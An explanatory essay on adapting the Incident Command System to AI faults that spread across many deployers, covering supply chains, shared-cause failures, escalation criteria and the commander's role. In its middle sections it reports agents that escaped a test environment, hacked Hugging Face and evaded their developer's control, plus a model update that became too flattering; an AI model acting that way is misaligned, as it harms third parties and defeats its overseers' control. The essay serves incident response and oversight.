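# The Incident Command System's span-of-control rule as a template for responding to AI failures across many deployments

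## How the Incident Command System works, and how one AI fault reaches many users

The Incident Command System (ICS) is the standard American method for organising an emergency response. Responders set up a temporary organisation when an incident starts, add roles as the incident grows, and disband the organisation afterwards. One person, the incident commander, sets the objectives and is responsible for the whole response, and each supervisor below the commander directs only a handful of people. California fire agencies developed ICS in the 1970s. Police, ambulance services and federal agencies now use it too, for floods, chemical spills and disease outbreaks as well as fires.

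A few developers train AI models that thousands of other organisations build into their products, so one fault can cause trouble in many places on the same day, among organisations with no common boss. Fire agencies face a somewhat similar problem in a bad fire season. Whether ICS could help with AI faults depends on what responders must do under it and on how those faults spread.

### The 1970 fires

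Between 22 September and 4 October 1970, 17 major fires driven by hot, dry winds burned half a million acres of southern California, destroyed nearly 700 structures and killed 16 people. Chase (1980), in *FIRESCOPE*, a report for the US Forest Service, judged that the fire agencies had cooperated well but lacked a single place to get current facts about all the fires. Without it, nobody could plan for the whole region, and it was hard, sometimes impossible, to decide sensibly which fire should get the scarce crews and engines. Crews struggled to reach each other by radio because of heavy traffic on many frequencies. The agencies also used different terms, organisation charts and procedures.

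So these were organisations that already wanted to help each other, and goodwill did not get them very far.

Congress approved research funding in 1971, and the next year the Forest Service and six California fire and emergency agencies began FIRESCOPE (Firefighting Resources of Southern California Organized for Potential Emergencies). The programme produced two systems. ICS organises the work at the scene of an incident. Multiagency coordination works across incidents, sharing information and setting priorities for scarce resources without commanding the responders.

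Agencies took years to adopt ICS. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the partners agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976 and used parts of ICS on real fires in 1978, and the state's main fire and emergency agencies formally adopted it in 1980. Chase, who had helped to run the research, admitted that consensus "remained an elusive goal" and that the design was the researchers' best judgement of what the agencies needed. A national wildfire group accepted ICS for wider use in 1981. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security made it part of the National Incident Management System (NIMS), the doctrine that states and cities must adopt to receive federal preparedness money.

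Under FIRESCOPE, no agency gave up its legal authority. Chase explained that each agency kept full command within its own jurisdiction unless it had expressly agreed otherwise. If a fire crossed a boundary, each agency could have its own incident commander, and the commanders coordinated their planning and supplies from a joint command post. In the modern arrangement, called unified command, such organisations agree joint objectives and run one response together. ICS has therefore never needed one organisation to own all the others. But its founders were public fire services with the same aim and geographic jurisdictions, whereas AI companies are linked by contracts and many of them compete.

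### Roles and the span-of-control rule

The smallest version of ICS has only an incident commander. If a single engine crew puts out a burning rubbish bin, its officer fills that role.

On a bigger incident the commander can open up to four sections. The operations section does the hands-on work, such as putting water on the fire. CCAHA (2020), an American conservation centre for art and historic artifacts, describes the other three. Planning writes the incident action plan, keeps track of the people and equipment on the incident and works out how to wind down the response. Logistics obtains and maintains staff, equipment and supplies, and plans communications. Finance and administration handles contracts, working hours, costs and compensation for injury or damage. CCAHA's account is one sign that ICS has spread well beyond wildfires.

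The commander opens a section only when there is work for it, and divides it further only when it gets too big. Chase described this feature in 1980, and it is still in the doctrine that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) teaches. FEMA's *Lesson 3*, from its introductory course on NIMS, lists 14 characteristics of incident management. Several of them are about preventing confusion over who is in charge:

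- Unity of command means that each responder reports to only one supervisor, so nobody receives conflicting orders.
- Transfer of command is the formal handover from one commander to the next. The outgoing commander briefs the incoming one, and all responders hear about the change.
- Responders should deploy only when someone with authority requests them. Uninvited help, however well meant, can overburden the commander.

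The span of control is the number of people or teams who report directly to one supervisor. FEMA's *ICS Principle* puts an effective span at three to seven, with five as the guideline. Fewer than three is generally inefficient, and more than seven is generally too many for one person to manage. FEMA's *NIMS Management* also gives one supervisor to five subordinates as the optimal ratio, but says that effective incident management "frequently necessitates ratios significantly different from this" and that responders should use their judgement. The nature of the task, the hazards and the distances between people can change the number.

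In FEMA's *ICS Feature*, the span should optimally not exceed five, whereas the NIMS course treats five as a target. This small difference matters less than the common mistake of quoting the rule as "five to seven", which cuts off the bottom of the range and turns the preferred number into the minimum. A supervisor with three teams would then seem to have too few, though three is fine by FEMA's standard.

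The rule also governs how the organisation grows and shrinks. FEMA's *Modular Organization* explains that when a supervisor has too many subordinates, the response can add a level, such as a team, group or branch, with its own leader. When a supervisor has too few, the response can merge units or send them home. Whatever the evidence for five as the number, these adjustments let the same system handle both a bin fire and a fire that crosses several counties.

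### From developer to deployer

An AI model usually reaches its users through several companies. The developer trains the model and controls its updates and its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. A cloud provider hosts models on its own computers and sells access to them, sometimes for several developers at once. A deployer builds a model into its own product or work, as a bank might with a customer-service chatbot or a hospital with software that summarises patients' notes.

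Businesses can get Anthropic's model Claude, for example, directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon sells Claude to its own business customers. If Claude starts giving one of those customers bad answers, the customer may well call Amazon first, even though Anthropic made the model.

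Chains can be longer than this. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from over 13,000 public documents, and built a network of about 9,700 organisations. In one chain, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In another, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. OpenAI also offers its models through Google Cloud, the cloud business of a rival developer. The same company can develop models in one relationship, host them in another and deploy them in a third.

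The network is highly concentrated. Cen and colleagues found that, among 1,204 companies with documented ties involving models, the most connected tenth accounted for about 85 per cent of those ties. Counting only supply relationships, they found 924 organisations within two steps downstream of Anthropic and 852 within two steps downstream of OpenAI. These figures cover only relationships that companies and journalists have written about, and the search started from 36 large model providers, so they are a poor guide to market share. They also omit private deals, so the real number of organisations that depend on each developer is almost certainly much higher.

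That gap is a practical problem for anyone responding to a fault. No complete public list shows who uses a given model, and the organisations in the chain cannot easily compile one. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AI Supply Chains* that an organisation typically knows its direct suppliers, may know its suppliers' suppliers, and generally does not know the whole network beyond them.

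Hopkins and colleagues also gave a formal account of why a deployer may be unable to repair a fault that comes from further up the supply chain. They treat the chain as a directed graph, in which each point is a model or a dataset and each arrow shows what went into what. Let *v* be the deployer's version of a model, and let *h* be whatever the deployer does to produce *v* from the components it receives, such as extra training on its own data. Control over *v* is "dispersed" if a supplier could change one of those components in a way the deployer cannot reverse, meaning that no *h* available to the deployer would make *v* behave as it did before. If the supplier makes such a change, the deployer has to accept it or find another supplier.

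A fire service can fight the fire in front of it, but an AI deployer might see its product fail, understand roughly why, and be unable to fix it.

### Four kinds of shared-cause failure

A shared-cause failure happens when one fault causes failures in many deployments at about the same time. There are at least four kinds, which differ in who can see the fault and who can fix it.

**A faulty model update** is a new version of a model that does some task worse than the old one. Deployers and their users will often notice the problem first, but each sees only its own product. The developer can see the traffic on its own service and is in the best position to compare complaints. It is also the only organisation that can repair the model, although a cloud provider may have to install the repaired version on its own platform. A deployer can go back to the previous version if its supplier still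 offers it. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got worse in spring 2026, customers could complain or leave, but only Anthropic could repair it. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) in April that the trouble had "specific technical causes" and that it had shipped the fixes.

**A weakness common to many models.** Someone might find a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards of models from five developers. The models could share this weakness because they were trained in similar ways or because their developers used the same supplier. Cen and colleagues found that the data company Scale AI had prepared or labelled training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Nothing suggests that this data was faulty, but a mistake by a shared supplier could end up in the models of all four competitors.

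The person who finds the weakness may be an outside researcher or an attacker. A developer that finds it in its own model has no particular reason to know that its rivals' models have it too. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish a flaw, a hazardous condition in a system, from an incident, an event that caused or could have caused harm. The same flaw could exist in many models for months before the first incident. Wei and Heim also expect knowledge of AI incidents to be scattered, and compare it with knowledge of pesticide poisoning, which in the United States comes from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and several government agencies.

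This kind of failure is probably the worst fit of the four for a single incident commander, because nobody can fix it for everyone. Each developer has to repair its own models. If a developer has published its weights, deployers who run their own copies have to install the repair themselves, and some never will. Warning people is also risky, because a description of a security weakness can help attackers.

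In a **hosting fault**, the model works, but the computers or software that serve it fail. Sometimes the service stops working, as on 23 November 2026, when requests to all of Anthropic's main Claude models began to return errors. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's public updates, which show that the company had identified the cause within 8 minutes and deployed a fix within 18. Service looked normal again after 78 minutes. The updates did not name the cause, but errors across so many models at once suggest a fault in the service around them. IsAIDownNow listed Anthropic's own apps and its direct service as affected, but none of the three cloud platforms.

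The fault can also start with a cloud provider. In the same month, a Microsoft outage affected police departments, schools and governments, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). In a case like that, the AI developer has to wait for the provider's engineers to fix the fault, as the provider's other customers do.

An outage is easier to notice than a fault that leaves the model running but makes its answers worse. Three separate bugs degraded Claude's answers in this way in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that one bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16 per cent of requests to one model in the worst hour. Another corrupted the text that some models produced. The third was an error in a compiler, the software that translates a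 program into instructions for a particular chip. To a deployer, all three would look much like a faulty update.

The repair also reached users at different times. According to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*, Anthropic corrected the routing bug on 4 September, then completed the fix on Google's cloud on 16 September and on Amazon's on 18 September, two weeks after the first correction. Anthropic's public log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September, a day before the work on Amazon's platform was complete, so a developer can
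 record a fault as resolved while some cloud customers still have it.

**Agents acting outside their limits.** An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running programs or sending payments, as well as producing text. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Cen and colleagues found 35 documents from 18 publishers about the incident. It involved only one developer and one victim, but it would have been a shared-cause failure if the same behaviour had appeared in a released model that thousands of deployers were running as an agent.

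The victim may be the first to notice such a failure, but may not know that the intruder is an AI agent or who runs it. The organisation running the agent has any records it kept of what the agent did, and can stop the agent and cancel its passwords and access keys. The developer can change the model so that other agents do not repeat the behaviour, but this takes longer. Stopping an agent does not restore a deleted database or reverse a payment that has already gone out.

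### An invented example: one update and 10,000 deployers

The faulty update should be the easiest of the four for ICS, because one organisation can make the repair. It is a fair test because if a single chain of command does not work there, it is hard to see how it would work for a weakness that rival developers share.

Suppose a developer sells one model through its own service and three cloud providers, much as Anthropic sells Claude. Of the model's 10,000 deployers, 4,000 buy from the developer and 2,000 buy from each cloud provider. These numbers are invented.

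On a Monday morning the developer releases an update. It goes live on the developer's own service at once, and the cloud providers install it at different times between Monday evening and Wednesday. The new version is better at most things, but when it copies figures out of a long document, it moves a decimal point in about one request in 500. The developer did not catch this error in testing.

By Tuesday, a hospital's software has put the wrong dose in a summary of a patient's notes, a lender's software has turned down an applicant because it misread her income, and an online shop's agent has refunded a customer ten times the price of a kettle. Each organisation thinks the bug is in its own product. All three products use the same model, which the shop bought from the developer and the other two bought from different cloud providers.

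The developer still has the previous version and can restore it on its own service within an hour, but it needs the cloud providers' help to restore it on their platforms. Only some deployers can switch back by themselves. Each of the four sellers knows only its own customers, and some of those customers have resold the model, inside their own products, to firms on none of the four customer lists.

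## Recognising that separate reports are one incident

ICS starts when the first responder reaches the scene. At a fire, the officer on the first engine takes command, looks at what is burning and radios for help. Nobody has to work out whether there is an incident, or whether flames at one end of a building and smoke at the other come from the same fire.

The invented example has no single scene to which a first fire engine could go. By Tuesday the hospital, the lender and the online shop are each investigating a bug, and each can see only its own product. Until someone compares the three complaints, nobody has a reason to appoint a commander, and the rest of ICS cannot be applied. The Californian fire agencies of 1970 also lacked a shared picture, but they knew that fires were burning.

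### Why one fault can look like thousands of small ones

A fault that makes answers slightly worse is much harder to spot than an outage, and some arithmetic shows why.

Suppose that all 10,000 deployers have the faulty update, and that each sends the model 100 requests a day that involve copying figures out of a long document. If the model gets one in 500 wrong, it makes about 2,000 errors a day, an average of 0.2 per deployer. The chance that a deployer gets no errors in a day is (499/500)^100, or about 82 per cent, and the chance that it gets two or more is under 2 per cent. So about 1,800 deployers get at least one wrong figure on a given day, but fewer than 200 get a second. One wrong figure looks like the kind of slip that language models make anyway. Few deployers check every answer, so there will also be far fewer complaints than errors.

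An AI failure across many deployments is more like an outbreak of food poisoning than a fire. The patients go to different hospitals, and somebody has to find out that they all ate at the same restaurant.

### From complaints to a declared incident

Responders need to do four things: collect the reports, compare them, declare an incident, and notify everyone else who may be affected.

A useful report covers what went wrong, when it started, which version of the model the product used, which company hosted the model, and which accounts or credentials (passwords, access keys or similar proof of identity) were involved. Even the version can be hard to establish, because some deployers request whatever version is newest and keep no record of when it changed, and a firm that bought the model inside another company's product may not know which model it has.

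The comparison looks for something that the reports share. In the example, with some invented times added, it might look like this:

| | Hospital | Lender | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Wrong dose in a summary | Income misread | Refund ten times too large |
| Bought from | Cloud provider A | Cloud provider B | Developer |
| Errors began | Tuesday morning | Monday night | Monday midday |
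| Model version | New | New | New |

The symptoms seem to have little in common, and a hosting fault is unlikely because there are three different hosts. Only the model version matches, which is weak evidence by itself. If 90 per cent of customers have the update, about 90 per cent of unrelated complaints will come from customers who have it.

Customers who are not complaining can help here. Suppose cloud provider C does not install the update until Wednesday. On Tuesday its 2,000 customers are still using the old version, and if their figures are correct, the update becomes the main suspected cause. This comparison is possible for only a couple of days, and somebody has to ask provider C.

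Reports of other kinds of failure have different details in common. Reports from customers of several developers point to a hosting fault if those developers all use the same cloud provider, and the same stolen credential in two organisations' records suggests that one intruder accessed both. A weakness common to many models is the hardest to find this way, because the affected products may share only the behaviour, and no version, host or credential.

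Once there is a plausible match, someone has to declare an incident, at least provisionally, by announcing that the reports probably belong together, naming the suspected cause, and saying who is in charge for now. The notice that follows should include the matching detail, such as the version number or account name, so that people know what to search for in their own records. Their answers then become new reports, so in practice responders will repeat these steps.

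### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found out they had the same incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested these steps between two real companies. OpenAI published its account in a technical report on 26 August.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents in a research environment messaging one another and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about the same environment. Responders traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded an internal service and it stopped working. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The hacking tests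 resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI's staff had now seen part of the problem three times. Responders had come across the agents' improvised message board on 27 June, but on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or understand why the agents' messages mattered. OpenAI declared an incident but defined it too narrowly, treating the outage as a security problem in one piece of software. It fixed that software and carried on.

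The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed because its monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security alerts, linked several signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know that the agents ran mostly on an internal research model that OpenAI was testing. It thought the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one with none. The post named no accounts or server addresses that other companies could have checked against their own records.

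OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a worried customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, still unaware that Hugging Face was involved. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. While dealing with its own break-in, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and found one of OpenAI's server names and the same third-company account. With three matches, coincidence was unlikely, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

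Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the same ending, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI realised what had happened when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. CTech, carrying a Reuters story, reported that the companies first spoke around 20 July, citing a Hugging Face co-founder and three people familiar with the investigation. That is compatible with the enquiry of 17 July if Reuters' sources meant the first conversation about OpenAI's own part in the attack.

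The delays look very different depending on where one starts counting.

| Starting point | Days until recognition on 20 July |
|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet (26 May) | 55 |
| First security alert (27 June) | 23 |
| OpenAI opens a security incident (5 July) | 15 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face begins (11 July) | 9 |
| Hugging Face's public disclosure (16 July) | 4 |
| OpenAI's third security alert (19 July) | 1 |

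The 23 days from first alert to recognition cover two separate problems. For the first 14 days, nobody had broken into Hugging Face, so there was no second company's report to match. The problem in that period was internal to OpenAI, which had several sightings of the same behaviour and did not combine them. The four days after 16 July better measure how long the two organisations took to connect their investigations once one had gone public.

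Those four days might have been fewer. A customer that asks whether its data is safe will usually get an answer only about its data. If the enquiry of 17 July had instead gone from one security team to the other, with a list of suspicious accounts and server names, the companies might have found the match that day. This is uncertain, because OpenAI had not yet found the stolen credentials and Hugging Face has not published when it noticed OpenAI's server name.

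It is also unclear how much an earlier response would have changed. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further. Stopping the 27 June run might not have been enough, since OpenAI shut down the affected service on 5 July and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July. A response that treated the agents' behaviour as the problem would have had a better chance.

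Almost all of this history comes from the two companies. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety research group, reviewed the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's investigation process (METR, 2026). No outsider has published a check of who knew what on 27 June or 5 July.

Recognising the reports as one incident also revealed victims beyond the two companies. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by late July OpenAI had found that its models had got into four accounts across four services, and that it said it would notify the owners. Even then, it took time to piece together what had happened. Each company's first public account covered the part of the incident it could see, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that the two accounts described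 different routes into Hugging Face's systems.

All this happened in a research environment at one developer, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. The incident therefore tests whether two organisations can recognise a common cause, but it is little guide to a fault in thousands of deployed products. In some ways it was an easy case, because both companies had security teams and detailed logs, and a stolen credential is an unusually precise match. A hospital that finds one wrong dose has nothing comparable. On the other hand, a developer that has just released an update knows exactly what it changed and when, and can look for complaints that start on that date.

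OpenAI has also handled a fault in a deployed model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company describes withdrawing a GPT-4o update worldwide after finding that the model had become too flattering. It also describes formal response plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call. So before the summer of 2026 OpenAI already had people whose job was to decide when an alert was serious, but having them did not settle what should count as serious.

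### A proposed set of escalation criteria

In April 2026, three months before the break-in, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposed rules for the related decision of when an AI incident needs a response from more than one country. The procedure has three possible results: "escalate", where countries mobilise together; "alert", where they share information or offer help; and "discard", where they take no international action.

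The procedure consists of eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order. It begins by asking whether AI helped to cause the event, and how confident the assessor is about that, and then whether the system is in scope. Next come three triggers for immediate escalation:

- A model has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
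- Someone has taken the weights of a model that could greatly help people to do harm, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to intervene in, correct or shut down an AI system.

None of these requires proof that anyone has been harmed. The closest precedent the researchers found is the international health rules, which require countries to report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, however mild it looks. They argue that waiting for confirmed harm is a mistake when the time to act is short, the likely harm is severe and permanent, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the effects. For example, a developer might know that someone has stolen its model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them. California's AI safety law and the EU's AI Act mostly require reports only after harm has occurred.

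The fourth criterion, the closest to the comparison step above, is whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones. There are three types of root cause, each with its own time limit. Incidents with a shared technical cause, such as the same model, dataset or supplier, should fall within about 30 days of each other. The limit is about 60 days for a shared context, such as several companies' companion chatbots harming similar users, and about 90 days for a similar behaviour that appears independently in different models. These limits are longer because the patterns take longer to notice. If the incidents match, the assessor treats them as one and adds their harms together.

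Any incident, or group of incidents, that reaches one of the top two levels on a five-level scale of harm is then escalated. Less severe incidents can also be escalated if they are spreading across borders or if permanent damage in one country affects others. Under the last criterion, a near miss that could recur elsewhere triggers an alert.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, then varied some details to see when the result would change. Five incidents came out as "escalate", including a state-backed hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code and sexualised deepfakes that users made with xAI's Grok. Two came out as "alert" and three as "discard".

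The deepfakes show why grouping matters. At the peak, users were producing about 6,700 images an hour. The researchers judged that a single image might rate only 2 or 3 on the five-level scale, while the whole collection would rate 4 or 5. But elsewhere in the study they report that the incident never reached level 4 in any category and escalated because it crossed borders. They were also inconsistent about scope. The criteria exclude no field of use, but in the test the researchers discarded a case of military targeting as out of scope. An on-call engineer responding at night is unlikely to apply the rules more consistently than the people who designed them did at a desk.

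When a report first comes in, a single company can reliably check only for technical causes. Finding the same behaviour in several companies' models requires reports from all of them, which in practice means a central body has to collect them. No such body has the data, because developers keep their records of model behaviour private, and public incident databases rely on news stories, use incompatible categories and are too slow for a live response. Reports from developers alone would also have missed one of the ten cases, an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, because the relevant records belonged to the platform's operator.

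Companies also measure overlapping problems in different units, such as people and conversations, so their figures can't be added together. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking each week. Anthropic has estimated how many conversations with Claude might distort a person's grip on reality, their values or their actions.

Some patterns would stay hidden even if every developer shared everything. A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites published disinformation intended to end up in AI training data, and an audit found that ten major chatbots repeated its claims 33 per cent of the time, a shared-cause failure across many competing products. National intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors connected the network to a wider Russian campaign, in which three of the four recorded incidents had left no meaningful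 trace in developers' systems. The connection took months or years to emerge, by which time a 90-day limit would have expired. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a shorter account of the work, suggests working out in advance who can see which data at each stage of an incident.

The July break-in is a good independent check on the criteria because it happened after the researchers wrote them. On 27 June, the question about loss of control would probably not have triggered anything, because OpenAI could have stopped the test and so had not literally lost the ability to intervene. But the researchers also describe this trigger as an AI system that has "evaded the control" of its developer, which fits agents on the open internet fairly well. The choice of wording could therefore decide whether the criterion is met.

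The rule for matching root causes would not have helped Hugging Face on 16 July, because the company did not know which model had attacked it. The rule might have been more useful in the following weeks, when Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The 90-day limit is meant for patterns like this, where three developers have the same kind of failure, provided the events happened close enough together.

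### Early declaration and false alarms

Declaring early catches more real incidents and also produces more false alarms. A simple model of the choice helps to show what the disagreement is about. Let *p* be the probability that the reports have a common cause, *L* the harm that declaring now would prevent if they do, and *C* the cost of a false alarm if they do not. Declaring now is better on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

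*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a missed incident is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, responders should declare a single incident once they think the chance of a common cause is above 5 per cent. They should therefore expect to raise false alarms quite often.

Gomez and colleagues also favour caution when the harm may be permanent. They measure permanence with a number *D*, from 0 (everything is recoverable) to 1 (nothing is). Early in an incident, the assessor uses the highest value of *D* that fits the first reports, and lowers it later if the facts allow. The reasoning comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that uncertainty about irreversible environmental damage is a reason for caution, because a later discovery cannot undo the damage. In the invented example, the developer can restore the old model in an hour, but a patient may already have taken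 the wrong dose.

Assuming the worst would raise too many alarms, because almost any complaint about a medical or financial product could be the first sign of something terrible. A developer with 10,000 deployers gets complaints every day, and most of them are unrelated. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that needless alarms would disrupt people's work and make them trust the process less. Each false alarm therefore makes the next real one less effective, so *C* is larger than the wasted hours alone would make it.

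Their test cannot show whether the criteria would produce one false alarm a year or one a day. Nine of the ten incidents came from a public database of AI incidents, so somebody had already judged them worth recording. A fair test of false alarms, which no one has yet run, would also include many ordinary complaints and would not tell the assessors which reports mattered.

Much of the conflict goes away if a developer can declare an incident without automatically stopping anything. ICS allows an incident to begin with one commander and no staff. For the faulty update, one engineer might make a provisional declaration and ask the four sellers whether anyone else has seen misplaced decimal points. Suppose acting early on a real fault would prevent 100 units of harm, and a false alarm causes 1 unit if the response is to ask questions and 25 if it is to withdraw the update from everyone. The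 formula then gives a threshold of about 1 per cent for asking and 20 per cent for withdrawing. A developer could declare an incident on Monday evening, on thin evidence, and decide on Tuesday whether to withdraw the update.

Pausing the internal test on 27 June would have done unusually little harm. It would have delayed some OpenAI researchers and inconvenienced no customers, so even a modest suspicion would have justified it. Under OpenAI's revised plan, staff are expected to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That seems right for a test, but it would be a dangerous rule for a model that hospitals are using, because a pause could itself hurt patients. In that case, the better first step is probably for the developer to warn the hospital, which then checks its doses by hand for a day. If the suspicion turns out to be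 wrong, the developer tells the hospital it can stop checking.

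## Appointing a commander and handing over command

PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting on-call engineers, tried the ICS rule that the first person to arrive takes command, but gave it up. According to its *Incident Response Training Course* (2018), people were so afraid of becoming the commander that about ten minutes would pass before anybody joined the incident call. PagerDuty now lets anyone start a response, including interns in their first week, but only trained people can command one.

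An AI developer would probably have the same trouble. The first person to notice a misplaced decimal point may work in customer support and not want to decide whether thousands of companies should lose access to the new model.

### What the commander does

Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large computer systems, explains the commander's job through an invented outage. Mary, the engineer on call, is trying to fix a service whose data centres are failing one after another. Managers keep asking her when it will be over. A colleague installs a change without telling her and makes things worse. Everyone is doing their job as they see it, but nobody knows what the others are doing, and Mary is too busy to find out.

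In the second version of the story, Mary asks another colleague, Sabrina, to take command as soon as a second data centre fails. Mary goes on looking for the fault. Sabrina keeps a shared record of events, sends the managers updates, brings in other engineers and tells them to put Mary's tasks first. At five o'clock she starts looking for people to take over for the night.

Commanding the response and investigating the fault are separate jobs because they compete for the same attention. An engineer reading thousands of lines of logs can't also be deciding whether to warn customers, and someone who has to answer the chief executive every few minutes is unlikely to find the bug. Microsoft similarly advises that the commander of an AI incident should combine what the experts know and does not need to be the deepest expert in the room. In a small incident one person can still do both jobs, as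 the officer of a single fire engine does. Under Google's rules, as in ICS, the commander holds every role they have not delegated.

Software companies took only parts of ICS. The full version has 36 named roles, according to Increment's *Embrace your inner incident commander*. Google uses four: command, operations, communication and planning. Only the operations team may change the system during an incident, a rule that would have stopped Mary's colleague.

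PagerDuty is stricter about the commander. In PagerDuty's *Incident Commander*, its guide to the role, the company tells commanders not to check graphs, read logs or repair anything. A commander who turns out to be the only person able to fix the fault should hand over command first. Otherwise the commander works through a short cycle:

1. Ask the experts what is wrong and how far it has spread.
2. Ask what they could do about it, and how risky each option is.
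3. Choose an option and ask whether anyone strongly objects.
4. Give each task to a named person, with a time limit in minutes.
5. Check whether it worked, and start again if it didn't.

Commanders must never begin a request with "Can someone", because everyone will assume that someone else is going to do it.

Some of this needs changing for AI. PagerDuty's course explains that the company modified ICS heavily because "things can be streamlined a bit when human life isn't on the line", but lives may well be at risk when hospitals use a model. PagerDuty also teaches that a wrong decision is better than no decision. That is sensible if the servers are already down and engineers can reverse a failed repair, but it is worse advice for a commander about to withdraw a model that a hospital is using overnight. In step 2, a commander handling an AI failure should also ask whether anyone could undo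 the action and who would be hurt in the meantime.

### When the commander becomes a bottleneck

Laura Maguire, who studied software outages for her doctorate at Ohio State University, doubts that a commander always helps. Over three years she examined 62 cases of incident response at four organisations, ranging from minor disruptions to outages that might have destroyed a business. Maguire (2020), in *The Secret Lives of SREs*, reported that incident command "can actually be counterproductive to fast resolution". (SREs are site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running.)

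She studied the cost of coordination, meaning the extra effort and delay of working with other people. In a 2019 article for ACM Queue, she described the response to an outage, which began when a user asked in a chat channel whether others were getting errors. About three minutes later, engineers sent a first notice to more than 77,000 users. Within seven minutes the responders had thought of eight possible causes and ruled out five, and within ten minutes ten people were responding.

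To bring in each of those ten people, somebody had to work out which skills were missing, find a person who had them, wait for an answer, explain what had happened so far and arrange access to the right tools. This is a small burden on a quiet day, but during a fast-moving failure it falls on the engineers who have the least time for it.

A commander should ease the burden of coordination, but Maguire argued that in unusual and escalating incidents the commander tends to become a bottleneck. The commander needs to understand the fault accurately to direct people well, and building that understanding takes time away from directing them. Engineers react by moving into private conversations, where they can think without interruption, and everyone else loses track of their progress. Companies often treat this as indiscipline and try to stop it, but Maguire thought it was a reasonable response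 to coordination that had come to take too much effort.

A standard queueing model shows how quickly a commander can go from coping to not coping. Suppose that requests for a decision arrive at random, and that the time needed to settle one also varies at random, with an average of five minutes. The commander can then settle 12 an hour. If ρ is the number of requests per hour divided by 12, the average wait before the commander starts on a request is

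5 × ρ / (1 − ρ) minutes.

With 6 requests an hour, the wait is 5 minutes. With 10 it is 25 minutes, with 11 it is 55, and at 12 the queue grows without limit. These figures are only approximate because real commanders deal with urgent requests first, but a commander who copes easily with 6 requests an hour may respond too slowly to be useful at 11.

Maguire's evidence for her conclusion is indirect. Her article's sentence about bottlenecks cites a 2001 chapter by David Woods and Emily Patterson, not a measurement from her own cases. Those cases came from real outages, and nobody can repeat an outage with and without a commander to compare the results. They are good evidence of how engineers behave under pressure, but they do not show how much time a commander saves or wastes.

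Maguire also accepted that a commander may be appropriate when events are slow and few people are involved, or when the outcome is fairly predictable. She begins her slides for *How Many Is Too Much?* by hinting that the audience will want to "rethink the need for an Incident Commander", and ends them more mildly, advising that command should be "A role, not THE role". In her alternative, "adaptive choreography", responders keep changing how they coordinate as the incident changes, and share jobs such as recruiting helpers and passing on news.

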